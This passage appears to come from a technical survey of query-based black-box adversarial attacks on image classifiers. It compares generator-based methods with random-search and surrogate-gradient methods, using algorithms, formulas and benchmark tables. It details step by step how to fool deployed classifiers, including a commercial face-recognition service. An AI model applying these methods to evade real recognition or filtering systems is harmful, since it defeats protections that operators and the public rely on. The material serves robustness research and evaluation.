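In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker trains a network for the purpose. An attacker can instead search over the inputs of a large image generator that someone else has trained and published. In 2026, an attack of this kind averaged fewer than 15 queries per success on ImageNet classifiers. It had no pixel budget, so it could change the weather, the background or the colour of an object, as long as the picture still looked natural. Its query counts therefore cannot be compared directly with those of bounded attacks.

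### Two kinds of image generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns a random code into an image, against a discriminator, which tries to tell generated images from real photographs. After training, nearby codes usually give similar images, so an attacker can search the space of codes, as AdvFlow does with its latent space. But a GAN's code is usually much smaller than the image, and the generator has no exact inverse. To attack a particular photograph, the attacker must first find a code that approximately reproduces it, often with a separately trained encoder.

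A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each of many steps, and a text prompt can steer the result. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do this in the compressed space of an autoencoder, whose decoder produces the final image. With a deterministic sampler, the attacker can run the steps backwards from a photograph to recover an approximate starting latent. The attacker can search over the latent at each step and over the prompt.

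### Success without a pixel budget

A bounded untargeted attack succeeds if the target model mislabels the altered image $x'$ and the perturbation stays within the budget. The budget keeps the true label fixed, since a photograph of a fish still shows a fish after every colour value has moved by a few steps. An unrestricted adversarial example replaces the budget with a judgement about content:

$$\hat y(x') \ne y \quad \text{and} \quad H(x') = y ,$$

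where $y$ is the correct label, $\hat y(x')$ the target model's prediction and $H(x')$ the label that a person would give. One query is enough to check the first condition, but the second requires people or some substitute for them.

The second condition matters because a generator can easily produce images that the classifier correctly assigns to another class. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, drew random faces from a GAN and gave them to a classifier that recognises 307 people. After 1,000 queries, they had found faces that the classifier identified as 183 of these people, and after 80,000 queries, as 305. They did not count these faces as adversarial examples, because a face may really look like the person the classifier identifies.

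### Latent-HSJA: moving one face towards another

Na and colleagues' attack, Latent-HSJA, uses only the predicted label. It needs two photographs, a source image and an image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. A pretrained encoder turns both into codes for StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on faces, with 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers each. The attacker trains nothing. The search starts from the target image's code $w$ and looks for the solution to

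$$\min_w \|w - w_{\text{src}}\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat y(G(w)) = y_{\text{target}} ,$$

where $G$ is the generator. It uses HopSkipJump (HSJA), an older decision-based attack. The attacker first finds the decision boundary by binary search between the two codes, then submits small random changes around that point. The changes that keep the target label show which way the boundary faces. The attacker steps away from the boundary on the target side and repeats the binary search towards the source.

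Because the image keeps the target label throughout, the success rate is 100% by construction. What matters is how close the face comes to the source. Na and colleagues measured this with the similarity score of a face-recognition network, where higher is better, and with LPIPS, a distance between the features that a neural network extracts from two images, where lower is better. For identity recognition, the results against a ResNet-18 were:

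| Queries | Similarity: HSJA on pixels | Similarity: Latent-HSJA | LPIPS: HSJA on pixels | LPIPS: Latent-HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

The GAN helps most with few queries, as expected from its small search space, and the pixel search does better after more queries. The scores also overstate Latent-HSJA's performance, because the result is compared with the GAN's reconstruction of the source instead of the original photograph, which leaves out the encoder's errors.

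It is also unclear whose face the result shows, because the search moves from one real person towards another and an image from partway through may resemble both. Na and colleagues did not have people check the results, and they concede that some examples were unacceptable even though the latent codes were close. On Clarifai, a commercial celebrity-recognition service that could recognise over 10,000 people, five attacks of about 20,000 queries each reached an average similarity of only 0.694. At their quoted price of $0.001 per query, each attack would cost about $20.

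### LGC: adding the decoded change to the photograph

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid most of the reconstruction error with a subtraction. Their attack, LGC, decodes both the altered code $z$ and the clean image's code $z_s$, and adds only the difference to the photograph:

$$x' = x + G(z) - G(z_s).$$

If the latent code is unchanged, the image is exactly the original. Here $G$ is the decoder of an ordinary autoencoder pretrained on ImageNet, not a GAN or a diffusion model. The attacker does not train any model and sees only predicted labels.

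The search uses the geometry of CGBA, an attack that works on pixels. Let $z_b$ be a code on the decision boundary at distance $R$ from $z_s$. In round $t$, the attacker uses the labels of $30\sqrt{t}$ random nearby codes to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. This direction and the line from $z_s$ to $z_b$ define a plane, in which the attacker draws a semicircle with $z_s$ and $z_b$ at its ends. The code $z_b$ fools the classifier and $z_s$ does not, so the arc must cross the boundary, and the attacker finds the crossing by repeatedly halving the angle $\psi$ between the line and a ray from $z_s$. The ray meets the semicircle at distance $R \cos\psi$ from $z_s$, so the new code is always closer to $z_s$ than the old one, and an angle of 60 degrees halves the distance.

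Unlike Latent-HSJA, LGC can be compared with pixel attacks, because Khine and colleagues report the Euclidean length of each perturbation. The table gives averages over 200 images or pairs of images from ImageNet. The targets are classifiers from 2015 and 2020 and a later, adversarially trained vision transformer (ViT). CGBA-H is a variant of CGBA with a different search path:

| Task | Target model | Queries | HSJA | CGBA | CGBA-H | LGC |
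|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 7.3 |
| Untargeted | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| Untargeted | ViT | 1,000 | 28.6 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 11.0 |
| Untargeted | ViT | 10,000 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Untargeted | ViT, adversarially trained | 10,000 | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Targeted | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 21.6 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 12.8 |
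| Targeted | ViT | 10,000 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 6.3 |

LGC did best in most of these tests. The paper claims a sixfold reduction for targeted attacks on ResNet-50, but this is relative to CGBA, which had hardly moved from its starting point. Compared with HSJA, the reduction is a factor of 1.7. On the undefended ViT, CGBA found smaller untargeted perturbations than LGC did once it had 10,000 queries.

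In untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries, adversarial training gave little protection against smooth perturbations. HSJA's median perturbation length rose from 3.7 on the undefended ViT to 8.7 on the defended one, while the median for CGBA, which searches low frequencies, stayed at about 1.4 and LGC's fell from 2.9 to 1.7. AdvFlow and AutoZOOM had also done relatively well on defended models with smooth patterns. Adversarial training helped against targeted attacks. With 10,000 queries, LGC's average length rose from 6.3 on the undefended ViT to 17.1 on the defended one, and CGBA's rose from 13.7 to 40.5.

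Khine and colleagues attribute part of the success to a larger search space. They prove that the differences $G(z) - G(z')$ between all pairs of decoded images form a set of dimension at most $2k$, where $k$ is the length of the code. But $2k$ is only an upper limit, and $z_s$ is fixed in an attack on one photograph, so the available changes are the decoder's outputs shifted by a constant, which adds no dimensions. The subtraction itself is a more convincing explanation for the quality of the images, which were blurred and discoloured without it.

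The comparison with Latent-HSJA on faces is less certain because its figures are identical to those in the 2022 paper, so they seem to come from a different classifier and different images from those used for LGC. The "SIM" score also appears to mean different things in the two papers, since Khine and colleagues call it structural similarity. The comparison for targeted attacks is also less certain. If the starting code misses the target class, LGC adjusts it with up to 50 gradient steps on a classification loss. These steps require a classifier with known weights, which Khine and colleagues do not name. If it was the target model, those attacks did not start as black-box attacks.

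### Querying the target during denoising

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses class probabilities to steer Stable Diffusion 2.0. The model's weights stay fixed. For each photograph, the attacker adjusts only the embedding of an empty prompt, so that the model can reproduce the photograph well.

The idea is to sample from a distribution that favours images close to the original and images that the target misclassifies. If each denoising step is a Gaussian, multiplying it by a factor that rewards misclassification approximately shifts its mean along the gradient of the target's loss. A white-box attack can compute that gradient, but Chen and colleagues estimate the direction with queries:

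1. Run the last five of 20 denoising steps backwards from the photograph to get a noisy latent.
2. Search for a change of at most 0.1 per entry that raises the probability of the strongest wrong class, using up to $Q$ queries on decoded images.
3. Take one denoising step with the original class as the prompt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the latent is clean, then decode it.

The search runs once on the noisy latent and once after each of the five denoising steps, so the limit is $6Q$ queries, or 360 for $Q = 60$ and 720 for $Q = 120$. Chen and colleagues tried six existing search methods. The methods that change all entries of the latent at once did best, especially ZOsignSGD, a relative of NES. With SimBA, which changes one entry at a time, the target model still had 71% accuracy after 720 queries.

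They also used the prompt in two ways. *Adaptive-target guidance* adds the runner-up class $c_{\text{tar}}$ to the noise prediction:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(c_{\text{ori}}) - \epsilon(\varnothing)] + s\,[\epsilon(c_{\text{tar}}) - \epsilon(\varnothing)],$$

where $\epsilon(c)$ is the noise predicted under prompt $c$ and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. By Bayes' rule, each bracket points roughly against the gradient of the log-probability of that prompt given the image. Because the denoising step subtracts the predicted noise, the last term pulls the picture towards the competing class. *Target-search guidance* keeps the original class but uses up to 61 extra queries per step to find a small change in its embedding that helps the attack.

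The table gives averages over eleven ImageNet classifiers from 2014 to 2022. FID compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, and lower values mean that they are more alike. APA-GC is the strongest of the transfer attacks in the comparison:

| Attack | Query limit | Accuracy left | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | – | 89.4% | 57.8 | – |
| APA-GC | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 | 0.220 |
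| Latent search | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 | 0.108 |
| Latent search | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 | 0.107 |
| With target-search guidance | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 | 0.111 |
| With adaptive-target guidance | 365 | 11.7% | 67.5 | 0.164 |
| With adaptive-target guidance | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 | 0.164 |

The unguided search fools about as many images as APA-GC while changing them less. Most of the effect comes from the queries, since ResNet-50 kept 85% accuracy under adaptive-target guidance alone but 21% under the latent search alone. However, Chen and colleagues did not run the same six search methods on pixels, so the experiments do not show whether searching a diffusion model's latents saves queries.

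The strongest version, adaptive-target guidance, is also the hardest to interpret because it deliberately moves the image towards another class. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can introduce features of that class, so some of its extra successes may be images that no longer clearly show the original object. The paper reports no check for this by people or by a second model.

Four adversarially trained Inception models kept 9.6% accuracy on average after 720 queries without guidance. These early defences come from a 2018 paper, so the result is weak evidence of how well the attack works against stronger ones.

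Chen and colleagues also adapted Latent-HSJA to the diffusion model and ran it against ResNet-50. The classifier's accuracy rose from 37.9% after 360 queries to 45.2% after 7,200, so more queries made the attack less successful. The search ends almost exactly on the decision boundary, and many of the images returned to their original class when saved with 8-bit colour values. LGC's final images also lie on the boundary, but Khine and colleagues do not report testing whether they stay misclassified when saved this way.

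### Searching over editing instructions

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* presents Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA), which searches over written instructions for editing a photograph. A small multimodal language model, Gemma 4 E4B, writes the instructions, and a pretrained image editor, FLUX.2, applies them. Neither model needs further training. ASA uses the attacked model's class scores and is limited to 100 queries per image.

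In each round, the language model writes three editing instructions, one to change the background, one to change the weather and one to change a material or colour. The editor applies each to the photograph, and the attacker queries the target with the results. The language model then receives the scores, builds on the best instruction and avoids what the others had in common. ASA also combines instructions, such as fog with a new background, and keeps a combination only if it brings the target closer to an error. The first round takes at most five queries.

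ASA's success rate was 94.1% on ResNet-50, with an average of 9.1 queries per success. On five newer undefended classifiers, it ranged from 77.9% to 90.9%, with averages of 11 to 14 queries. With the same limit of 100 queries, AdvFlow succeeded on 18.6% of images against ResNet-50 and on 3% to 8% against the newer models. But AdvFlow and the other methods tested against ASA were built for small perturbations, while ASA could replace the whole background, so the gap reflects both a better search and an easier task.

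ASA did best on two adversarially trained models, with 95.9% and 97.7%. This is unsurprising because adversarial training prepares a classifier for small perturbations, not for changes such as snow or new paint.

The language model that writes the instructions also checks each apparent success. It compares the edited image with the original and rejects the image if the main object has changed or the edit looks implausible. A separate rule counts an attack as failed if the instruction named the predicted class, as 0.9% to 6.5% of instructions did. The ASA paper reports no human check.

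An independent check would be useful because ASA changes features that distinguish some ImageNet classes. Colour, for example, can decide the correct label among ImageNet's many bird species and dog breeds. A small language model might accept a recoloured bird as the same species when a birdwatcher would identify it as a different one.

In transfer tests, images made against a Swin transformer fooled the ten other classifiers on 37% to 62% of attempts, whereas AdvFlow's images fooled them on at most 10.5%. The higher rates may reflect a weakness that many classifiers share. They could also arise if some edited images no longer showed the original object clearly, since many classifiers would then reject the original label.

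ASA's successful instructions were also reused on 21,500 new photographs of the same classes. Instructions found against Swin led it to misclassify 36.7% of the new images, compared with 27.5% for instructions from a version without the structured search. These figures include any images that Swin would have misclassified without an edit, so the nine-point difference is more informative than either rate.

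### Realism, fidelity and computing time

An attack can produce images that look more natural but are less similar to the originals. In ASA's tests, its images scored 5.30 on NIMA, an automatic rating of photographic quality, while AdvFlow's scored 4.74. But similarity to the original, measured with features from the vision model DINOv2, was 0.78 to 0.80 for ASA and 0.98 for AdvFlow. NIMA rates an image without comparing it to the original, so it cannot detect when a realistic image shows something different.

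The diffusion attack also changes the pixels more than the usual budgets allow. Chen and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of about 23.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.069 per colour value, or 17 of 255 steps (the conversion is this report's own). A budget of 0.05 would limit the typical change to at most 0.05. Much of the change probably comes from encoding and decoding the photograph, since images from the SimBA version, which rarely fooled the target, still differed from the originals by about 0.060. LGC's untargeted perturbations on ResNet-50 were far smaller, at about 0.006 after 10,000 queries, because its subtraction removes most of the encoding and decoding error.

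| Attack | Distance from the original | Check of the true label | Computing time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-HSJA | Face similarity and LPIPS, against the reconstruction | None reported | 0.12 s in the diffusion version |
| LGC | Euclidean length, SSIM, LPIPS | None reported | Not reported |
| Diffusion search | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and others | None reported | About 0.005 s, plus about 8 s per image |
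| ASA | DINOv2 similarity, FID | The language model that proposes the edits | Roughly 1 to 3 s |

(SSIM compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images.) The times per query are estimates from the reported totals. For the diffusion attacks, they are based on the extra time needed when the query limit rose from 360 to 720 on an L40 graphics card. ASA's total was 26 seconds per image on a newer and faster B200. Because ASA submits so few images, an attacker who pays for each query or faces a strict query limit may accept that computing time.

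Dropping the perturbation budget lets attacks test classifiers on fog, snow and unfamiliar backgrounds, which occur in practice but cannot be produced by a search limited to a few steps per colour value. However, a fixed budget makes attacks comparable and makes it safe to assume that the true label has not changed. Without one, an attack can use fewer queries by making larger changes, and its success rate depends on an untested assumption that the altered image still belongs to its original class. Khine and colleagues partly address this for LGC by also plotting success rates at fixed thresholds of SSIM and LPIPS. ASA's results are good evidence that classifiers remain sensitive to changes of scene, but much weaker evidence that ASA searches more efficiently than the bounded attacks.

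## Attacks that do without a learned generator

Unlike a plain NES search, TREMBA and CG-Attack use surrogate models and a generator trained on them. When they need fewer queries than NES, the saving may come from the generator, from the surrogates alone or from a better search. Attacks without a generator help to separate these explanations. Square Attack uses no surrogate and trains nothing. P-RGF and the later GFCS take gradients directly from a surrogate and also train nothing. For untargeted attacks on undefended ImageNet classifiers, the query counts of these simpler attacks are in much the same range as those of attacks with learned generators.

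### A random search over squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, gave up gradient estimates altogether. The attacker first covers the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within a stripe, each colour channel moves up or down by the full perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, with a random sign. Each later iteration takes one query:

1. Take the current side length $h$ from a fixed schedule and pick a random position for a square of $h$ by $h$ pixels.
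2. For each colour channel, add either $2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$ to the whole square, at random.
3. Clip the image to the budget. Every value in the square now lies exactly $\varepsilon$ above or below the original, except where it would go past black or white.
4. Query the target model. Keep the new image if its margin loss is lower than the best so far, and otherwise discard it.

The first square covers 5% of the pixels, and its area halves eight times on a fixed schedule. For a 224 by 224 image and a limit of 10,000 queries, the side shrinks from 50 pixels to 35 after ten queries, to 25 after fifty and to 3 by the end.

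Andriushchenko and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives average queries over successful attacks, with medians in brackets:

| Target model | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack | Square Attack: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 957 (218) | 471 (95) | 197 (24) | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 727 (136) | 129 (39) | 73 (11) | 0.0% |
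| VGG16 | 394 (36) | 95 (43) | 31 (1) | 0.0% |

Krone and colleagues got similar counts in 2026 when they reran Square Attack on Inception v3 with the same budget and limit. The attack averaged 221 queries, with a success rate of 99.6%.

The median of 1 query on VGG16 means that random stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the images. So a very low median at this perturbation budget is weak evidence that a generator has learned anything about the target. With a budget of 4/255, less than a third as large, Square Attack averaged 424 queries on VGG16, 652 on ResNet-50 and 1,013 on Inception v3.

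Square Attack uses a hand-made prior rather than a learned one. It changes square patches of pixels, with one random sign per color channel, and needed 73 queries on average on ResNet-50. When Andriushchenko and colleagues instead changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions, with a separate random sign for each value, the average rose to 401. Squares with separate signs took 153 queries, and scattered pixels with one sign per channel took 339, so most of the saving comes from changing a compact patch. A convolutional network processes an image through small square windows, and Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, of all shapes with a given area, a square contains the most complete windows. A square patch can therefore have a large effect on the network's first layer.

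In Feng and colleagues' tests, CG-Attack, which uses a learned generator, averaged 77 to 210 queries with three surrogates trained on the target's own training images. Square Attack averaged 31 to 197 without surrogates, at the same budget and query limit. The two studies used different targets and images, but both tested SignHunter, which allows a rough comparison. Square Attack used between 33% and 57% of SignHunter's queries on the three models above. The two ends of CG-Attack's range are 35% and 66% of the corresponding ends of SignHunter's. On this evidence, CG-Attack's surrogates and flow gave it little advantage over a good random search.

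At this budget, Huang and Zhang reported averages for TREMBA that were lower than any of Square Attack's, but when Feng and colleagues reran TREMBA, its averages were near or above Square Attack's highest.

### Learning when to shrink the squares

The size schedule took more manual design than any other part of Square Attack. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, replaced it with a network that has two hidden layers of ten neurons each. At every query, the network takes the number of queries used so far and a running measure of how often recent squares have lowered the loss, and outputs the next side length. A second network of the same size determines the square's colour, while its position remains random.

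The networks were trained on 1,000-query attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, against a single adversarially trained ResNet-18 whose weights were known. The training objective was to make each square harm the classifier as much as possible at the next step, without considering later steps. After training, the attack on the target needs no surrogate model.

Yatsura and colleagues tested this version, Meta Square Attack, on 16 defended CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255. The table shows how many percentage points lower it pushed the models' accuracy than the better of two hand-made schedules:

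| Query limit | Average gain | Range over the 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 to 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 to 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 to 1.0 |

The learned schedule mainly makes the attack faster. On one model, it reduced accuracy to 63.9% with 500 queries, while the original schedule needed 1,000 queries to reach 63.5%. With 5,000 queries, the resulting accuracies were only one point apart. On another model, the early gain came from the size network, since the colour network made almost no difference at 500 queries and lowered accuracy by less than a point at 2,500.

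The gain was larger for targeted attacks on undefended ImageNet models, even though the networks were trained only on CIFAR-10. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and 5,000 queries, the success rate rose from about 55% to 84% on ResNet-50, from 77% to 95% on VGG16 and from 23% to 36% on Inception v3 (calculated from the reported accuracies). Part of the gain is probably due to a poorly tuned baseline. Yatsura and colleagues kept the starting square size that Andriushchenko and colleagues had recommended for targeted attacks, but that recommendation was based on attacks with up to 100,000 queries.

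Some of the benefit of learning doesn't require a model of images or perturbations. Two tiny networks trained on one classifier learned how to pace a search, and what they learned also worked on other data sets and architectures.

### P-RGF: random directions that lean towards a surrogate

An attacker who does have a surrogate can use its gradient without training anything on it. P-RGF, by Cheng and colleagues, estimates the target's gradient from $q$ directions, much as NES does, but tilts every direction towards the surrogate's gradient. Let $v$ be that gradient, scaled to length 1, and let $r_i$ be a random vector of length 1 at right angles to $v$. Each direction is

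$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\; v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\; r_i ,$$

and the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x)}{\sigma}\, u_i .$$

The attacker searches only along the surrogate's gradient when $\lambda = 1$ and only at right angles to it when $\lambda = 0$.

The best $\lambda$ depends on how well the surrogate agrees with the target. Write $\alpha$ for the cosine between $v$ and the target's true gradient, and $D$ for the number of colour values. Cheng and colleagues derived

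$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{D+2q-2}, \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{D+2q-2}, \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(D+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2 D q - \alpha^4 D (D+2q-2) - 1} & \text{in between.} \end{cases}$$

The attacker can estimate $\alpha$. One extra query, a small step along $v$, gives the component of the target's gradient along $v$, and dividing this by the gradient's length gives the cosine. The squared slope along a random unit direction is on average $1/D$ of the gradient's squared length, so the attacker can estimate the length by measuring the slope along a few random directions, multiplying the mean square by $D$, and taking the square root. The length changes slowly during an attack, so the attacker needs to re-estimate it only occasionally.

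Putting numbers into the formula shows how little agreement is enough. For an image with 150,528 colour values and $q = 50$, the upper threshold corresponds to a cosine of only 0.026. Fifty random directions would reach about 0.018 by themselves. If the surrogate's gradient does better than 0.026, the attacker should follow it alone and save the fifty queries. Mixing pays only for cosines between about 0.003 and 0.026, where the surrogate is nearly useless. At a cosine of 0.01, for example, $\lambda^*$ is about 0.011. (Cheng and colleagues can also restrict the random directions to a coarser grid, which makes them more informative, so the surrogate should then have to agree better before it is worth using alone.)

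### GFCS: surrogate gradients first

The next attack takes this reasoning further. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, argue that earlier attacks trusted surrogates too little. GFCS stands for "Gradient First, Coimage Second", and it never estimates the target's gradient:

1. Pick a surrogate at random. Compute the gradient of its margin loss between the two classes that the target model currently ranks highest.
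2. Move the image a step of length 2 along this gradient, bring it back within the budget if necessary, and query the target. If the attack has made no progress, try the same step in the opposite direction.
3. If both steps fail, try the next surrogate. Once all have failed, give every class a random weight between −1 and 1, and use the gradient of the surrogate's weighted sum of class scores as the direction. Draw new weights until a step succeeds.
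4. After any successful step, return to the loss gradients.

The directions in step 3 come from an earlier method called output-diversified sampling. They span the coimage, the set of directions that change the surrogate's outputs when it is treated as linear around the current image. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs, so this space has at most 1,000 dimensions, out of 268,203 for an Inception v3 input. TREMBA's code is similar in size, with 1,568 numbers. GFCS therefore gets a small search space from the surrogate without training a decoder, and recomputes it at every step.

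Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 ImageNet images per target with a limit of 10,000 queries. They limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to $\sqrt{0.001 D}$, about 12.3 for a 224 by 224 image, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.032 per colour value. Every attack in the table used the same surrogate, a ResNet-152. SimBA-ODS uses only the random directions from step 3. LeBA also updates its surrogate with the target's answers, and had 1,000 extra images on which to do so before the test. The figures are median queries, with success rates in brackets:

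| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, default settings | 128 (99.95%) | 62 (100%) | 282 (99.25%) |
| P-RGF, better settings | 48 (99.90%) | 16 (99.95%) | 90 (99.00%) |
| SimBA-ODS, default step of 0.2 | 117 (99.45%) | 91.5 (99.65%) | 275 (95.10%) |
| SimBA-ODS, step of 2 | 15 (99.65%) | 11 (99.90%) | 36 (98.50%) |
| LeBA | 8 (100%) | – | 27 (99.45%) |
| GFCS | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) |
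| GFCS without the fallback | (58.55%) | (75.90%) | (38.25%) |

GFCS's median of 6 queries is about the number of steps needed to reach the limit of 12.3 in a straight line. On the typical image, GFCS is therefore a transfer attack that checks its progress after every step. Without the fallback, the attack fails on 24% to 62% of images.

Larger steps account for much of the improvement over older attacks. Lengthening SimBA-ODS's step from 0.2 to 2 cut its median query count on VGG16 from 117 to 15. GFCS reduces the count further, but by less. P-RGF's median fell by a factor of 2.7 to 3.9 when Lord and colleagues gave it another attack's settings. If a learned generator beats P-RGF at P-RGF's default settings, part of its lead may therefore come from tuning.

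The same study also compares GFCS with Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. GFCS succeeded on more images at low query counts, so even one surrogate helps when the attacker uses it well.

Lord and colleagues also tested a learned prior that is the same for every image. They collected adversarial perturbations from many images, extracted their principal components and searched along these directions one at a time. This took far fewer queries than changing single pixels, but no fewer than using the fixed waves of the discrete cosine transform, which need no training. The principal components of ordinary photographs did worse than either set of directions, though better than single pixels. GFCS did far better than all of them. Its advantage seems to come from adapting the prior to each image, which a surrogate's gradient does without further training. TREMBA's encoder also takes the image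 as input, so this result is evidence against fixed learned directions but not against every generator.

### Comparisons with the learned attacks

Mahmood and Rathbun observed that papers on new attacks often leave out other strong ones, and few papers directly compare generators with these simpler attacks. Lord and colleagues did not run TREMBA, explaining that its output layer enforces a limit per colour value rather than a Euclidean one, and that a targeted attack needs a new generator for each class.

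The best evidence for a learned generator is Huang and Zhang's own comparison, in which TREMBA needed fewer queries than a version of P-RGF with the same four surrogates. However, only TREMBA had the images used to train the generator. TREMBA's results against BASES, which, like P-RGF, has no generator, were mixed with equal surrogates.

P-RGF compares well with the meta-learned predictors. In Ma and colleagues' untargeted CIFAR-10 tests, it needed far fewer queries than Meta Attack and sometimes almost as few as Simulator Attack, even though it used only one surrogate and the Simulator was trained on attacks against 14 classifiers.

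Yin and colleagues' tests of MCG come closest to isolating what a generator adds to Square Attack. But MCG also uses a surrogate, which Square Attack alone lacks, so the large query saving on CIFAR-10 reflects both the surrogate and the generator. Starting Square Attack from a perturbation made by MI, the ordinary transfer attack in the same study, might save a similar number of queries.

### When the surrogate's gradient misleads

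One could argue that the results above mostly concern easy cases. A surrogate's gradient would be expected to work in an untargeted attack on an undefended network similar to the surrogate. Learned generators might be useful in targeted attacks, against dissimilar networks, or against adversarially trained ones.

The reply has some support for targeted attacks. Lord and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class, using four surrogates. More than half of the images needed the fallback at least once, and the attack would have failed on most of them without it. GFCS still considerably outperformed SimBA-ODS, the only other attack in that test. The loss gradient fails more often here, but other directions from the same surrogates can make up for it, though this takes many more queries.

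TREMBA's lead over P-RGF was also largest in targeted attacks, where it reached a factor of 8.3, more than the gain Lord and colleagues got from better settings. Square Attack averaged 4,584 queries for targeted attacks on Inception v3 with a perturbation budget of 0.05, while TREMBA averaged around 1,100 on other networks with a smaller budget. A generator trained for one target class seems to have a real advantage if the attacker only needs that class. Generators in general do not share this advantage, since CG-Attack and MCG both saved few queries in targeted ImageNet attacks.

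Weak transfer hurts both approaches. With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, following the loss gradient alone succeeded on 38% of images against Inception v3 and 76% against the related ResNet-50. The fallback raised the success rate on Inception v3 to 98.6%, and using four surrogates cut the median number of queries from 18 to 9. However, all of these networks were convolutional and had learned the same ImageNet classes, and Lord and colleagues left it to future work to find networks on which good transfer fails.

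Learned generators performed badly in some harder tests of transfer. CG-Attack fell far behind SignHunter when its only surrogate was trained on different classes from the target, and in the 2026 tests it succeeded much less often on newer classifiers than on ResNet-50. An attacker who doubts that the surrogate resembles the target may do better without one. Krone and colleagues (2026) report that their attack, which needs neither a surrogate nor pretraining, took 22.5% fewer queries at the median than existing attacks of the same kind on a ViT-B/16 vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

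There is little evidence that surrogate-gradient attacks work well against adversarially trained models. GFCS, using four surrogates, was the most efficient attack on an adversarially trained Inception v3. But that model had been trained only on single-step attacks, and multi-step white-box attacks were already known to break it. The attacks in *RobustBlack*, most of which are transfer-based, nearly always failed against a robust ResNet-50.

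Generators trained on surrogates have not clearly solved this problem. In the earlier tests, TREMBA did no better than SignHunter on defended models, and MCG did not raise Square Attack's success rate. AdvFlow, which needs no surrogate, is the better candidate. It succeeded on 40.2% of images within 10,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 model with Fast adversarial training. In Yatsura and colleagues' tests on another network with the same defence, Square Attack reached about 39% and Meta Square Attack about 40% within 5,000 queries. Differences between the two networks could mask a modest advantage for either AdvFlow or Square Attack, but AdvFlow seems unlikely to have a large one.

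## How query counts are averaged and what independent tests find

Most comparisons between learned attacks and simpler ones use average query counts, which depend on how researchers treat the images an attack fails on. In one experiment, TREMBA uses either 15 or nearly 100 times fewer queries than AutoZOOM, depending on the rule. Query counts also leave out the work an attacker does before the first query. In the largest independent comparison, an attack with a learned generator ranks first, closely followed by P-RGF, which uses surrogate models but no generator.

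### Which images enter the average

Suppose half the images are easy to attack and half are hard. Attack A fools the target on all of them, using 100 queries per easy image and 5,000 per hard one. Attack B uses 200 queries per easy image and fails on all the hard ones. Averaged over successes only, A uses 2,550 queries per image and B uses 200, even though A did better on every image.

Averages from real experiments have the same problem because some images are hard for every attack. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 29 query-based attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found images on which all of them failed or needed many queries. Plots of the target's decision boundaries suggested that these images lie far from any boundary. The average for an attack with a low success rate therefore tends to cover easier images.

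Du and colleagues do not state how they averaged Meta Attack's queries, but they appear to have followed the usual practice of counting only successful attacks. The main comparison in *AdvFlow* averages queries only over images on which all four attacks succeed. This compares the attacks fairly on those images but leaves out the harder ones, and adding a weak attack would change every other attack's average.

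The results for the Free model show how much this can matter. AdvFlow averaged 924 queries over all its successes but 422 over the common ones. AdvFlow succeeded on 41.2% of images and SimBA on only 35.5%, so the common set contains at most 35.5% of images. By this report's own calculation, the successes left out of AdvFlow's lower figure took up to about 4,100 queries on average.

Huang and Zhang charge for some of the failures. Let $q$ be an attack's average over its successes, $s$ its success rate, $s_{\max}$ the highest success rate in the comparison and $Q$ the query limit. They report

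$$q' = \frac{(s_{\max} - s)\, Q + s\, q}{s_{\max}} .$$

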